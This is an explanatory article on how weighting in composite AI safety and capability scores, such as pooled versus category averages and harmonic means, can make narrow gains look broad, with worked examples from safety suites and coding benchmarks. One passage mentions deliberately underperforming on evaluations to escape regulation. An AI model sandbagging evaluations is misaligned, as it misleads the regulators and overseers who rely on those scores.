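# How weighting in composite AI safety and capability scores can hide gains concentrated in a few tasks

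## How many test results become one score

A composite score combines a model's results on several tasks, categories or benchmarks into one number. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a rule for marking the answers. AI companies publish composites for capability, by averaging marks in mathematics, science and programming, and for safety, by turning thousands of responses to harmful requests into one refusal rate. Every composite gives each of its parts some weight, even if nobody chose that weight deliberately. When a few parts have much of the weight, a model can improve only on those, do worse on others, and still get a higher total.

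Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) opens with two typical composite scores. The company's language model, Beam, refuses or redirects 88.9 percent of harmful requests and complies with 81.5 percent of harmless ones. The 88.9 percent is the unweighted mean of fifteen rates, one per category of harm, which range from 83.3 percent for biological weapons to 96.0 percent for adult sexual content. The full tables appear later in the report, but a reader who stops at the abstract sees only the composite.

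### Why people want one number

Developers compare versions of a model throughout training. Reflection AI ran its safety suite, Iris Safety Evaluations, on intermediate versions of Beam to see where safety got better or worse, and used the results in decisions about the launch. When fifteen rates move in different directions, two engineers could disagree about which of two versions is better. A single score ends the argument, though it may not show which of them was right. Competition between companies also encourages the use of single scores. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, a review of 210 safety benchmarks, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) describe an older culture of capability testing in which one metric combines performance into a single score and the top scorer counts as the state of the art.

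Buyers use scores as a rough sign of quality. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) suggest that this could help deter companies from underperforming on purpose to escape regulation, since customers may take a low score to mean a poor model. They make this point in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, a study they wrote as outside experts for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

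Regulators need a line that a model either crosses or doesn't, and it is much easier to draw a line through one number than through fifteen. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold on training computation to single out the most advanced models, and a recital in the *AI Act Documents* calls for benchmarks and indicators of capability to supplement it. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose a way to do that. In their worked example the score is

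$$2.60\,a + 3.27\,b + 2.30\,c + 1.98\,d - 5.25$$

where *a* to *d* are a model's results, as fractions, on MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), GPQA-diamond (very hard science questions), MATH-level-5 (mathematics) and HumanEval (programming). Ten more points on GPQA-diamond add 0.33 to the score, while ten more on HumanEval add 0.20. The multipliers come from principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the direction along which the models' results vary most. The threshold is whatever score a chosen reference model gets: 0.99, if the regulator picks GPT-4o. They also offer a simpler version in which the enforcement authority may set the weights itself, by its own estimate of what each benchmark is worth.

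*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard for generative AI services from the Standardization Administration of China, is in force. It requires at least 90 percent of a model's sampled outputs to be free of 31 listed types of risk.

### Items, categories and benchmarks

An item is a single question, prompt or problem that an evaluator scores. A category is a group of items on one subject or harm, such as fraud or weapons. Categories make up a benchmark, and a composite score may combine several benchmarks.

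Real suites often have more layers than that. In the conversational part of Reflection AI's suite, each item is one turn, made up of a request and the model's response. When the request is harmful, Beam passes if it declines or "pivots" to helping with another goal, such as by pointing to safety resources. It fails if it answers at all, even vaguely. Each category has 100 conversations, of which 60 have a single turn and 40 have about three turns on average. The longer conversations therefore supply roughly 120 of a category's 180 turns, so they get two thirds of the weight in an average over turns but only 40 percent in an average over conversations. This difference is easy to miss, and it arises before anyone decides which harms matter more.

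Benchmarks usually score each item as a pass or a fail. Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 166 rely mainly or wholly on the share of items passed or failed, and only 36 distinguish levels of severity. In most suites, then, all failures within a category count equally, and only the weights between categories can make some failures count more than others.

### The pooled average and the category average

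Let $n_k$ be the number of items in category $k$, let $p_k$ be the share of them that the model passes, and let $K$ be the number of categories. The pooled average is the average over all items:

$$\text{pooled} = \frac{\sum_k n_k\,p_k}{\sum_k n_k}$$

Many papers call it the micro average. The category average, or macro average, takes the rate for each category and counts every category equally:

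$$\text{category} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k p_k$$

Both are weighted sums, $\sum_k w_k\,p_k$, with weights that add up to one. A category's stated weight is $w_k$, the share of the composite that the formula assigns to it. This weight is the category's share of the items in a pooled average and $1/K$ in a category average.

Pooling weights each subject by its number of prompts, so whoever wrote the suite chose the weights by writing 500 prompts on one subject and 50 on another. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) makes a similar point about suites that mix harmful and harmless requests. A permissive model does well if most of the items are safe, whereas a cautious one does well if most are unsafe. Any weighting that balances the two kinds of request involves a design decision about how much a missed block should count relative to a needless one.

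The Chinese standard sets a minimum number of questions for each risk, but a model can fail every question on one risk and still score above the pass mark. In the reference method of the Standardization Administration of China, the tester draws at least 1,000 questions at random from a bank of at least 2,000. The bank needs at least 50 questions on each of 17 risk types, including the promotion of terrorism or extremism, and at least 20 on each of the other 14. If a bank of exactly 2,000 had 50 questions on terrorism, a model that failed all of those and passed everything else would score about 97.5 percent, above the required 90 percent. A separate test requires the model to refuse at least 95 percent of the questions that it ought to refuse. The bank for that test may have as few as 500 questions, with 20 per type, so a model that refused none of the terrorism questions and all of the others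 would still have an expected score of 96 percent.

Averaging by category keeps large categories from outweighing small ones, and the method works for whole benchmarks as well as for individual test items. In capability testing, *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), a paper on multilingual training data, averages the benchmarks within each category and then averages the categories, so that a category with more benchmarks does not dominate. If one category holds five benchmarks and another holds one, each of the five gets a tenth of the total and the lone benchmark gets half. A flat average would give each of the six a sixth. The lone benchmark may not deserve half, since equal weight for categories is also a choice of weighting, and its effect depends on where somebody drew the category boundaries.

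The two averages can differ considerably on the same data. *RePolicy* (Jiang, Zhang et al., 2026) tests a safeguard, a model that reads the record of an AI agent's actions and labels it safe or unsafe. The paper uses six benchmarks of 289 to 2,653 records and gives each a sixth of the overall score, expressly so that the largest, AgentHazard, would not outweigh the smallest, OpenAgentSafety. The score on each benchmark is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that the safeguard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. In a pooled F1, AgentHazard would carry about half the weight for an accurate safeguard, because it holds 2,653 of the 5,433 unsafe records.

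Reporting both the equal-weight and pooled averages takes little extra work, and the gap between them is informative. *Gate AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026) reports both for a detector of attacks on language models, tested on 16 public datasets. Goehausen and Sousa explain that when the equal-weight average is lower than the pooled one, the system is doing well on a few large datasets but worse on smaller ones. When it is higher, weaker results on the large datasets are lowering the pooled average.

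### One update, three verdicts

In this invented example, a company runs a safety suite of 1,000 harmful prompts in five categories before and after updating its model. Each rate is the percentage of prompts that get a safe response.

| Category | Prompts | Before | After | Pooled weight | Category-average weight | Importance weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 500 | 70 | 90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
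| Fraud | 200 | 90 | 90 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Self-harm | 150 | 90 | 90 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Drugs | 100 | 90 | 88 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Weapons | 50 | 90 | 80 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The last column holds importance weights, which somebody sets by judging what matters. Here, they judged that failures on weapons and self-harm do the most damage. Multiplying each rate by its weight and adding the products gives three composites.

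| Composite | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled average | 80.0 | 89.3 | +9.3 |
| Category average | 86.0 | 87.6 | +1.6 |
| Importance-weighted score | 88.0 | 85.8 | −2.2 |

The company could therefore use the same 2,000 responses to report that its model has become much safer, slightly safer or less safe, and the arithmetic would be correct in each case.

Unsafe responses fell from 150 to 50 on harassment, but rose from 10 to 12 on drugs and from 5 to 10 on weapons. The pooled average reflects only the net drop of 93. This example treats the rates as exact, though in a real test five more failures in fifty prompts could be chance. The gap that Goehausen and Sousa watch also changes sign. Before the update, the category average was six points above the pooled average because harassment, the biggest category, lowered the pooled average. Afterwards, the category average was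 1.7 points below it.

A hundred fewer unsafe responses on harassment is still a real improvement, and it may well be the most important one if most user requests involve harassment. A company that set out to fix its weakest category and succeeded has good reason to report it. But it would be a mistake to read the 9.3 points as a broad gain, because two categories did not change and two got worse.

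Published results show the same pattern. Jiang and colleagues trained their safeguard in two stages, first on worked demonstrations and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct judgements. During the second stage, the overall score rose from 86.95 to 88.15. Scores on five of the six benchmarks rose, but the score on OpenAgentSafety fell from 72.20 to 62.79. The overall score rose even though the benchmarks were weighted equally, which gives that small benchmark far more influence than pooling would.

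### What to ask about a rise

Three questions get mixed up when people argue over a number like 89.3, and they need different evidence.

Readers cannot tell from a composite score alone which weights went into it. Even with a simple average, they need to know which results it covers. *Yuvion LLM* (2026), a report on a model for content safety, uses plain averages for most of its benchmark groups but leaves spam and flooding out of one summary score, in effect giving that category a weight of zero. The report defines its composites and advises reading them together with the results for each benchmark, since the tasks differ in difficulty and form.

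The weights alone don't show which categories produced a gain. A suite's score can rise entirely because of one category even when the weights are equal, as the category average does in the invented example. Calculating each category's contribution also requires the category results from before and after the change.

Recalculating a composite score with different weights, or with one part left out, can show whether a conclusion holds under other reasonable choices. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), which combines several benchmarks of how models affect people's wellbeing, reports checks of this kind. Giving every benchmark equal weight changed parts of the ranking, especially on the negative criteria. On the positive criteria, the model Terra had a small lead over another model, Luna, but leaving out either of two benchmarks reversed it. Terra's lead on the negative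 criteria held whichever single benchmark the evaluators dropped.

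## Finding the weight each task really carries

A task's effective weight is how much it actually moves the composite score or the ranking, which can differ from its stated weight. Raising one task's result by a point, keeping the others fixed, and recomputing the composite gives that task's effective weight on the score. In a weighted average, the composite always moves by the stated weight. In the invented suite, one more point on harassment adds 0.50 to the pooled average and 0.20 to the category average, whatever the model's other results. With other formulas, the change depends on the model's results, so the same task can have quite different effective weights for two models.

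An "unweighted" score gives every entry equal weight, but somebody still has to decide what counts as one entry. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) averages the metrics within each benchmark and then averages the benchmarks, so that each one "contributes equally to the overall average". The benchmarks' stated weights are therefore equal, but their effective weights may not be, because those also depend on category size, whether changes are in points or percentages, the averaging formula and how widely the models' scores differ.

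### Category size

*Nation-based peer assessment of Europe's Sustainable Development Goal performance* scores countries on 166 equally weighted indicators. Because 57 of them concern the environment, that category makes up 34 percent of the index. The study's term for this is "embedded weight". Categories in a pooled average also get their weights from the number of items they contain.

Readers can find such weights by counting items if the items are labeled, but those within a single benchmark often aren't. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) grouped the questions in each of 19 multiple-choice benchmarks by how similarly a model responded to them, then measured how evenly the model's performance was spread over the groups. When they removed questions that were too alike, accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, shifted substantially. Accuracy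 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, stayed comparatively stable. The original PubMedQA score seems to have depended a good deal on which kinds of question were most common in the benchmark.

Duplicated tests add weight in the same way. For this reason, *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) splits the weight among overlapping benchmarks, and METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, gives less weight to each task from a large family.

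### Points and percentages

Suppose a model improves from 2 to 6 percent on one task and from 80 to 84 percent on another. Both gains are 4 points. As relative changes, they are +200 percent and +5 percent. A relative change divides the gain by the starting score:

$$\frac{\text{after}-\text{before}}{\text{before}}$$

When gains are measured relative to the starting score, a point gained from a start of 2 counts forty times as much as one gained from a start of 80. The average of the two relative gains is 102.5 percent, and nearly 98 percent of that average comes from the task that started at 2.

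Relative changes in safety scores also depend on whether a company counts safe or unsafe responses. If the same two results are rates of safe responses, then unsafe responses fell from 98 to 94 percent on the first task and from 20 to 16 percent on the second. Those are relative drops of about 4 percent and 20 percent, so the second task now counts almost five times as much as the first, although the responses are the same. Both calculations are legitimate, and a buyer may want to know that failures fell by a fifth, but an average of relative changes is hard to interpret without the starting scores.

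Papers don't always make clear whether a reported gain is relative or in percentage points. *Prompt2Skill* (Ni, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes instructions for language models. The abstract gives its average improvement as "10.8%" and the introduction as "10.8% points". For a model that starts at 50 percent, the first would mean a rise of 5.4 points and the second a rise of 10.8.

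### The harmonic mean

The harmonic mean of $N$ results divides $N$ by the sum of their reciprocals:

$$H=\frac{N}{\sum_i 1/x_i}$$

The harmonic mean of 1, 1 and 0.01 is 3 / (1 + 1 + 100), or about 0.03, while the ordinary average is 0.67. All three tasks have the same stated weight, but the lowest-scoring one contributes 100 of the 102 in the denominator, or 98 percent.

This share of the denominator is the task's effective weight, because it determines how much a small change in the task's result moves the composite. If a task supplies 98 percent of the denominator, a 1 percent rise in its result (from 0.01 to 0.0101) raises the composite by about 0.98 percent. Doubling the worst result, from 0.01 to 0.02, raises the composite from 0.029 to 0.058, while doubling one of the good results, from 1 to 2, raises it only from 0.0294 to 0.0296. A developer who wanted a higher score would therefore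 work on the worst task and ignore the others.

### The SWE-fficiency audit

Ma, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-fficiency*, use a harmonic mean to score AI agents that make software run faster. Their benchmark has 498 tasks from nine Python code libraries. In each task the agent gets the library's code and a slow job, and has to speed up the job without breaking the library's tests. A human expert has already done this, and the agent's result is a ratio:

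$$r=\frac{\text{speedup from the agent's edit}}{\text{speedup from the expert's edit}}$$

If the expert made the job 5 times faster and the agent made it 1.2 times faster, the ratio is 0.24. An edit that fails the tests is scored as if the agent had left the code alone. The composite is the harmonic mean of the 498 ratios, and Ma and colleagues count any ratio below 0.001 as 0.001 so that near-zero results don't dominate.

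They dominate anyway, as Chen, Sun and colleagues found in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (July 2026). They took the published results of eight models and computed each task's share of the denominator:

$$w_i=\frac{1/\max(r_i,\,0.001)}{\sum_j 1/\max(r_j,\,0.001)}$$

The task with the most weight had between 6.3 and 33.6 percent of the total, depending on the model. The top five together had between 31.4 and 73.1 percent, and the top ten had between 58.5 and 82.8 percent. If every task had equal weight, ten of them would have 2 percent.

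The 33.6 percent comes from one task for Claude Opus 4.5, the model with the highest official score, 0.225. Its ratio on that task was 0.00134, so the task adds about 746 units to a denominator of about 2,213. If the model had matched the expert on that one task out of 498, its score would have been 0.34, about 50 percent higher. The model beat the expert on 212 tasks, but even if its code had run infinitely fast on all of them, its score would still have been below 0.25. A task on which the model equals the expert adds only one unit to the denominator, and a task on which it beats the expert adds less, so further gains on those tasks can barely change the score.

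Chen and colleagues also rescored the results with the lower limit raised from 0.001 to 0.5. A task with a very bad score then adds at most 2 to the denominator, where before it could add 1,000.

| Model | Official score | Official rank | Rank with limit at 0.5 | Median ratio | Tasks faster than expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.225 | 1 | 3 | 0.986 | 212 |
| GPT-5 | 0.157 | 2 | 5 | 0.950 | 228 |
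| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.155 | 3 | 1 | 1.006 | 258 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.148 | 4 | 2 | 1.004 | 259 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.116 | 5 | 7 | 0.858 | 164 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.106 | 6 | 6 | 0.919 | 185 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.102 | 7 | 4 | 0.993 | 235 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.031 | 8 | 8 | 0.497 | 38 |

Six of the eight models change rank, and 8 of the 28 pairs change order. The oddest comparison is between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 has the lower official score, even though it beat the expert more often and, according to Ma and colleagues, broke the tests on 11 percent of tasks, compared with 18 percent for GPT-5.

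On its median task, Claude Opus 4.5 achieved 98.6 percent of the expert's speedup. Ma and colleagues summarise their results by writing that agents achieve less than 0.23 times the expert's speedup on average. That is correct for a harmonic mean, but many readers will take it to mean that the best model typically achieves about a quarter of the expert's speedup.

A second comparison used GSO, a similar benchmark of 102 tasks with a much simpler scoring rule. A task counts as a success if the agent's code is correct and at least as fast as the reference solution. The official GSO and SWE-fficiency rankings disagree on 9 of the 28 pairs of models, and GPT-5 is seventh on one and second on the other. When Chen and colleagues scored the SWE-fficiency results by a GSO-style rule, the disagreements fell to 6, and the rank correlation between the two benchmarks (1 would mean identical order) rose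 from 0.45 to 0.76. When they used the harmonic mean for both, the disagreements rose to 11 and the correlation fell to 0.24. So the scoring rule explains part of the mismatch, and the tasks must explain some of the rest.

### The case for punishing near-total failures

Ma and colleagues had a good reason to choose the harmonic mean, which is a standard way to average speedups. The speedup on each task is the running time of the expert's code divided by that of the agent's code, so the harmonic mean reflects total waiting time. If 498 jobs each took one minute with the expert's code, they would take about 4.4 minutes on average with Claude Opus 4.5's code, and one of them would take more than twelve hours. Someone running all 498 would care more about that job than about the 212 on which the model beat the expert, yet it would barely affect an ordinary average of the speedups.

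An ordinary average also lets high scores on some tasks offset low scores on others, so a model could fail every terrorism question and still reach the Chinese standard's pass mark.

Chen and colleagues accept that severe slowdowns can reasonably be penalised, but they object that the ranking doesn't show whether one model is better across tasks or just had fewer severe slowdowns. They use a limit of 0.5 only to show how much the results depend on that choice, and don't propose it as the right one. A user who can't tolerate even one severe slowdown has reason to prefer the official score, though someone who times each edit and throws away the bad ones would learn more from the median.

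A low ratio doesn't always mean that the agent made the code slower. One expert edit in the benchmark made a job about 249,000 times faster. An agent that left that code untouched would get the minimum ratio of 0.001 and add 1,000 to the denominator, about twice the combined contribution of 498 tasks on which it matched the expert. Missing such a large speedup is a failure, but a different one from making software slower, and the composite treats them alike.

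### The spread of scores across models

A ranking depends on differences between models. If every model scores 95 on a task, the task cannot affect the order, however large its stated weight. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) studies this problem in composite indicators, the indices that rank countries or universities. It points out that a stated weight in an average is a rate of exchange, which shows how many points on one component make up for a point lost on another. People nevertheless choose and read weights as measures of importance.

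They give the example of a dean who rates staff on publications, teaching and administration, with a weight of one third each. If the three are uncorrelated and the variance of the publication scores, a measure of their spread, is seven times that of each of the others, publications account for 7/9 (78 percent) of the variance in the final ratings, and teaching and administration for 1/9 each. (The paper prints 1/63 for those two, but its own formula gives 1/9.) The dean can fix this by rescaling the scores to have equal variance. But even then, if teaching and administration are correlated with each other at 0.7, the squared correlation with the final rating is 0.23 for publications and 0.66 for each of the others, so a researcher could fairly complain that teaching counts almost three times as much as publications.

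To measure a component's influence, Paruolo and colleagues use the correlation ratio, which they also call the main effect:

$$S_i=\frac{\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathrm{E}[\,y\mid x_i\,]\big)}{\operatorname{Var}(y)}$$

Here $y$ is the composite and $x_i$ is the score on component $i$. To estimate $S_i$ for a task in an AI benchmark, one would plot each model's composite against its score on that task, fit a smooth curve through the points, and divide the variance of the fitted values by the variance of the composites. $S_i$ is the share of the variance in the composite that would disappear, on average, if that task's score were held fixed. When the curve is a straight line, $S_i$ is the squared correlation between the task score and the composite.

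Psychometrics, the science of mental testing, already used the name "effective weight" for an older measure, the covariance of $w_i x_i$ with the composite divided by the variance of the composite. These weights add up to one and are easy to compute in a spreadsheet. Paruolo and colleagues object that they can be negative and that they miss curved relationships. $S_i$ also has a drawback, since its values can add up to more than one when components are correlated.

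In the real indices they examined, the stated weights were a poor guide to each component's influence. The 2009 Human Development Index gave its four components stated weights from 11 to 33 percent, yet fixing any one of them would have removed between 78 and 84 percent of the index's variance. The components were so strongly correlated that the weights were "little more than cosmetic". In the Sustainable Society Index, two components had equal stated weights of 2/7, but fixing one would have removed about two thirds of the variance and fixing the other about a tenth, because some of the components were negatively correlated.

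Changing the stated weights doesn't always give each component its intended influence. Becker, Saisana and colleagues (2017), in *Weights and importance in composite indicators*, examined an index of how countries govern their oil, gas and mining industries. One component had a weight of 0.4 but 30 percent of the influence, while the other three had weights of 0.2 and between 21 and 28 percent of the influence each. To get the intended influence, the designers would have needed a weight of −0.46 on one component, which would penalise countries for doing well on it. Adjusting the weights worked better for an index of how well land retains water. Its five components had equal weights but between 10 and 31 percent of the influence each. Because they were only weakly correlated, a modest change in the weights made their influence equal.

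These methods suit indices with many countries. With only the eight models in the SWE-fficiency audit, any estimate of $S_i$ would be rough and would change whenever a model was added or removed. A simpler check is to look at the range of scores on each task.

An image-recognition benchmark from 2019 is a clear example. *A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark* (Zhai, Puigcerver and colleagues, 2019) averaged accuracy over 19 tasks, each with a stated weight of 1/19. With 1,000 labelled images per task, models trained on labels plus a rotation exercise averaged 71.5, against 71.2 for models trained on labels alone. The combined method led by 96.2 to 78.8 on one task, counting objects in simple scenes, but trailed by about 0.7 points on average over the other 18. With the full training data, both methods scored 100 on the counting task, so it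 had no effect on the difference between their averages.

Zhai and colleagues also tried seven other ways of combining the 19 results, including the geometric mean and average ranks. Each resulting ranking had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) above 0.87 with the original, which means that roughly 93 percent or more of the pairs of models kept their order. Hidden weights matter much less when the gaps between models are wide and appear on many tasks than when a lead of 0.3 points comes from one counting task.

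## Choosing equal or importance weights

The designer of a composite score has to decide what counts as one unit, whether some units deserve more weight than others, and whether a gain in one can offset a loss in another. The unit has to be chosen first, because equal weights depend on it. In the invented suite, such choices changed the result for the same update from a 9.3-point gain to a 2.2-point loss.

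### What counts as one unit

Counting every item equally makes sense when the items match what users ask, because the pooled average then estimates how often a harmful request will get a safe response. A company that wants to know whether its model is safe across many kinds of harm, including rare ones, would do better to count categories equally. When different teams wrote the benchmarks and used different scoring rules, it is natural to count whole benchmarks equally, since a pass on one may mean something different from a pass on another.

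When categories contain different numbers of prompts, weighting the categories equally weights the prompts unequally, and vice versa. In the category average, for instance, one weapons prompt counts ten times as much as one harassment prompt.

Weighting benchmarks equally can give a limited test a lot of influence. Jiang and colleagues give AgentHazard a sixth of their overall score, although it contains only unsafe records and, as they point out, cannot reveal false alarms. A safeguard that labelled everything unsafe would score 100 on it. Their own safeguard had its biggest lead over its best competitor, 5.47 points, on this benchmark. The effect on the total is small in this case. Without AgentHazard, the safeguard's lead over the overall runner-up, Claude Sonnet 4.6, shrinks from 3.98 to 3.69 points.

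### Equal weights

Equal weights are easy to defend. Anyone with the category scores can recompute the total, nobody has to argue that weapons matter four times as much as fraud, and a company can't adjust the weights after seeing the results. The last advantage is substantial because a company that picks weights after seeing the results can choose those that most raise its own model's score. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (OECD and Joint Research Centre, 2008), a guide to building country rankings, describes a method called "benefit of the doubt" that gives each country whichever weights raise its score the most. In an index of technological achievement, this method puts Finland, the United States and Sweden in joint first place.

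Index makers also fall back on equal weights after a dispute. In *An Assessment of Weighting Methodologies for Composite Indicators*, Sharpe and Andrews (2012) describe how the makers of the Index of Economic Well-Being, which combines consumption, wealth, equality and economic security, switched to equal weights after critics said the index was biased against sustainability.

But even with equal weights, whoever defines the categories decides how much each topic counts toward the average. Suppose the invented company splits weapons into firearms, with 20 prompts, and explosives, with 30, and that both scores fall from 90 to 80. The suite now has six categories, and their average falls from 86.7 to 86.3, a loss of 0.3 points after rounding. With the original five categories, the same responses produced a gain of 1.6. Splitting harassment in two instead would have produced a gain of 4.7.

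An evaluator can guard against this by fixing the categories before testing or by borrowing an existing list. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (Hudson, 2026) takes the second approach for the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. It sorts 452 public benchmarks into 41 work activities from a US Department of Labor list, and then into 38 business domains from a banking-industry standard. Hudson argues that such lists are less prone to selection bias than lists evaluators make themselves. But no public benchmark covers 17 of the 41 activities, including negotiating and coaching staff, so those activities have no influence on the scores.

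The OECD adds that equal weights can disguise the lack of any basis for choosing others. They may reflect a considered view that the categories matter about equally, or just a wish to avoid arguing over weights, and readers can't tell which from the score.

### Severity

The easiest way to judge a set of importance weights is to work out how many unsafe responses in one category count as much as one in another. In the invented suite, harassment has a weight of 0.10 and weapons 0.40. One more unsafe response lowers the harassment score by 0.2 points, because that category has 500 prompts, but lowers the weapons score by 2 points, because that one has 50. After weighting, the composite falls by 0.02 points for harassment and 0.8 for weapons. The company is therefore counting one unsafe response about weapons as heavily as 40 about harassment.

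The figure of 40 may not need to be exact. The update removed 100 unsafe responses on harassment and added 2 on drugs and 5 on weapons. If a drugs failure counts the same as a harassment failure, the update does net harm when a weapons failure is more than 98/5, or about 20, times as bad as a harassment failure. People who disagree about whether weapons should have a weight of 0.3 or 0.4 may still agree on whether that ratio is above or below 20.

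HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, builds severity into the marking of each answer. Physicians wrote criteria for 5,000 conversations, and each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the rule for one question:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{sum of points, positive and negative, for the criteria met}}{\text{sum of all positive points available}}$$

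The total is the plain average of these scores over the questions.

A few heavily weighted criteria can decide the result. In *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) describe a failure by their own company's medical assistant. A user asks about a haemophilia patient whose blood pressure keeps dropping after a joint bleed. An answer earns 10 points for telling the user in the first sentence or two to call for help, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for giving specific doses of clotting factor. It loses 10 if it never directs the user to emergency help. The assistant met only the criterion on fluids and incurred the penalty, so it scored 7 − 10 = −3 points out of 25, or −0.12. Opening with a sentence telling the user to call for help would have earned 10 points and avoided the penalty, raising the score by 0.8 to 17 out of 25, or 0.68.

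Evaluators handle negative scores differently. Ravichandran and colleagues raise them to zero before averaging, as does *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents summarise clinical evidence, which borrows the HealthBench rule. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes HealthBench Professional, a later test, as setting a lower limit only on the final mean. The choice affects how much a dangerous answer can lower the average. Suppose a question has 10 positive points available, and an answer earns none of them and triggers two 10-point penalties. It scores −2, enough to cancel two perfect answers. If evaluators raise that score to zero, the dangerous answer counts the same as a merely useless one.

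HealthBench also accounts for severity only within each conversation. Its average weights all conversations equally, so one about a bleeding patient counts no more than a routine note about slightly high blood pressure.

*NPCBench* (2026), a test on a cancer of the nose and throat, has much milder penalties. For its consultation part, clinicians divided 10 positive points among the requirements for each of 103 items. A major error deducts two points and a minor error deducts one, with a minimum score of zero per item. An otherwise perfect answer with one major error still scores 8 out of 10, and it would take five to bring the score to zero. Whether that is too lenient depends on what counts as a major error, but a doctor might not accept that a major error is always exactly as bad as two minor ones.

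Expert weights are hard to check. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analyses physicians' judgements of whether an answer met a criterion. Exactly two physicians graded 94.1 percent of the cases, so most disagreements were one against one. Even if physicians always agreed on whether a criterion was met, they might disagree about how many points it should carry. A grader could accept that an answer never mentioned emergency help and still think −10 too harsh.

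Different users may also need different weights. *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages* (Murali, Afroogh and colleagues, 2025) rates models' responses to simulated children on nine dimensions of safety, using weights taken from earlier research on risks to children. The weights emphasise emotional safety and privacy for the youngest group, and respect for boundaries and resistance to manipulation for teenagers. The models averaged 0.797 with simulated users aged 9 to 11 and 0.715 with those aged 6 to 8. Because the weights change with age, some of that gap could come from the weights rather than the models' behaviour. Rescoring both groups with one set of weights would show how much.

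An evaluator who wants to collect severity weights can give each expert a fixed budget of points to divide among the categories. The OECD finds that this works for at most ten or twelve categories, and that answers become inconsistent beyond that, so Reflection AI's fifteen categories of harm would be too many. Experts may also give points to whatever needs urgent attention rather than to the most severe harms. If the current model is bad at refusing weapons requests, that is a good reason to improve those refusals, but it doesn't make a weapons failure more severe.

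### Frequency and economic value

Evaluators often weight by frequency when they choose the tasks, without putting any weights in the formula. For *OmegaUse-OfficeVal*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 1,715 office tasks from people who do such work, then cut them to 100. They didn't balance the types of task, so common types fill more of the benchmark. Experts kept only long and fairly difficult tasks, so the benchmark reflects how common each type is among such tasks, and a quick formatting job that people need every day has no weight.

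Economic value can enter the same way. *DAYJOB* (2026) reports that GDPval, another benchmark of professional work, takes its 1,320 tasks from the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. Other benchmarks put a price on each task. *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (2025) reports that OpenAI's SWE-Lancer has over 1,400 software tasks from the freelance marketplace Upwork, with payouts totalling $1 million. Weighting tasks by their payouts turns a model's score into the money it would have earned. A developer cannot easily tune these weights, because clients set them long before anyone tested a model on the tasks.

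However, prices are very uneven, so a few expensive tasks can outweigh many cheap ones. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 freelance projects worth $143,991 in total. The median project cost $200, but a few cost more than $10,000, which raised the average to $633. When projects are weighted by price, each of those few counts for more than 50 median projects. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 each completed 2.1 percent of the projects, or about five, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned $1,280 and Grok 4 earned $858. A version of GPT-5 that operated a computer through its screen also earned $858, from about two projects. Of the agents tested, Manus ranked first on both measures, with 2.5 percent of the projects and 1.2 percent of the money. A single $10,000 project would have earned an agent more than five times as much as Manus made.

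With successes this rare, the dollar ranking mostly reflects which few projects each agent happened to complete. Zhou and colleagues provide a better test of the weights because their tasks give partial credit. They scored the same 100 tasks with equal weights, with weights based on how long people needed to do them, and with weights based on price. The three scores are on different scales, so they can only be compared within a column.

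| Model | Equal weights | Weighted by time | Weighted by price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 17.91 | 30.13 | 93.51 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 17.51 | 34.73 | 106.50 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17.00 | 31.29 | 95.96 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.48 | 27.14 | 79.33 |
| MiniMax M3 | 13.82 | 30.81 | 76.97 |

GLM-5.2 leads by 0.4 points with equal weights, but it is fourth when tasks are weighted by time and third when they are weighted by price. Qwen3.7-Plus beats it by about 15 percent on both weighted scores. MiniMax M3 rises from last place to third when longer tasks count for more. An employer who wants to save hours has good reason to prefer Qwen3.7-Plus. The equal-weight score, on which the top three are close, might reasonably guide an employer who hands out many small jobs.

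Practitioners supplied real prices for about a fifth of the tasks, and experts estimated the rest. Even a real price shows only what someone paid. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for professional work, warns against treating pay or working hours as the actual economic return, which also depends on how much human checking the output needs.

### Statistical informativeness

Hudson gives more weight to benchmarks that help to tell the best models apart:

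$$w_b=\text{discrimination}_b\times\text{coverage}_b\times\text{recency}_b$$

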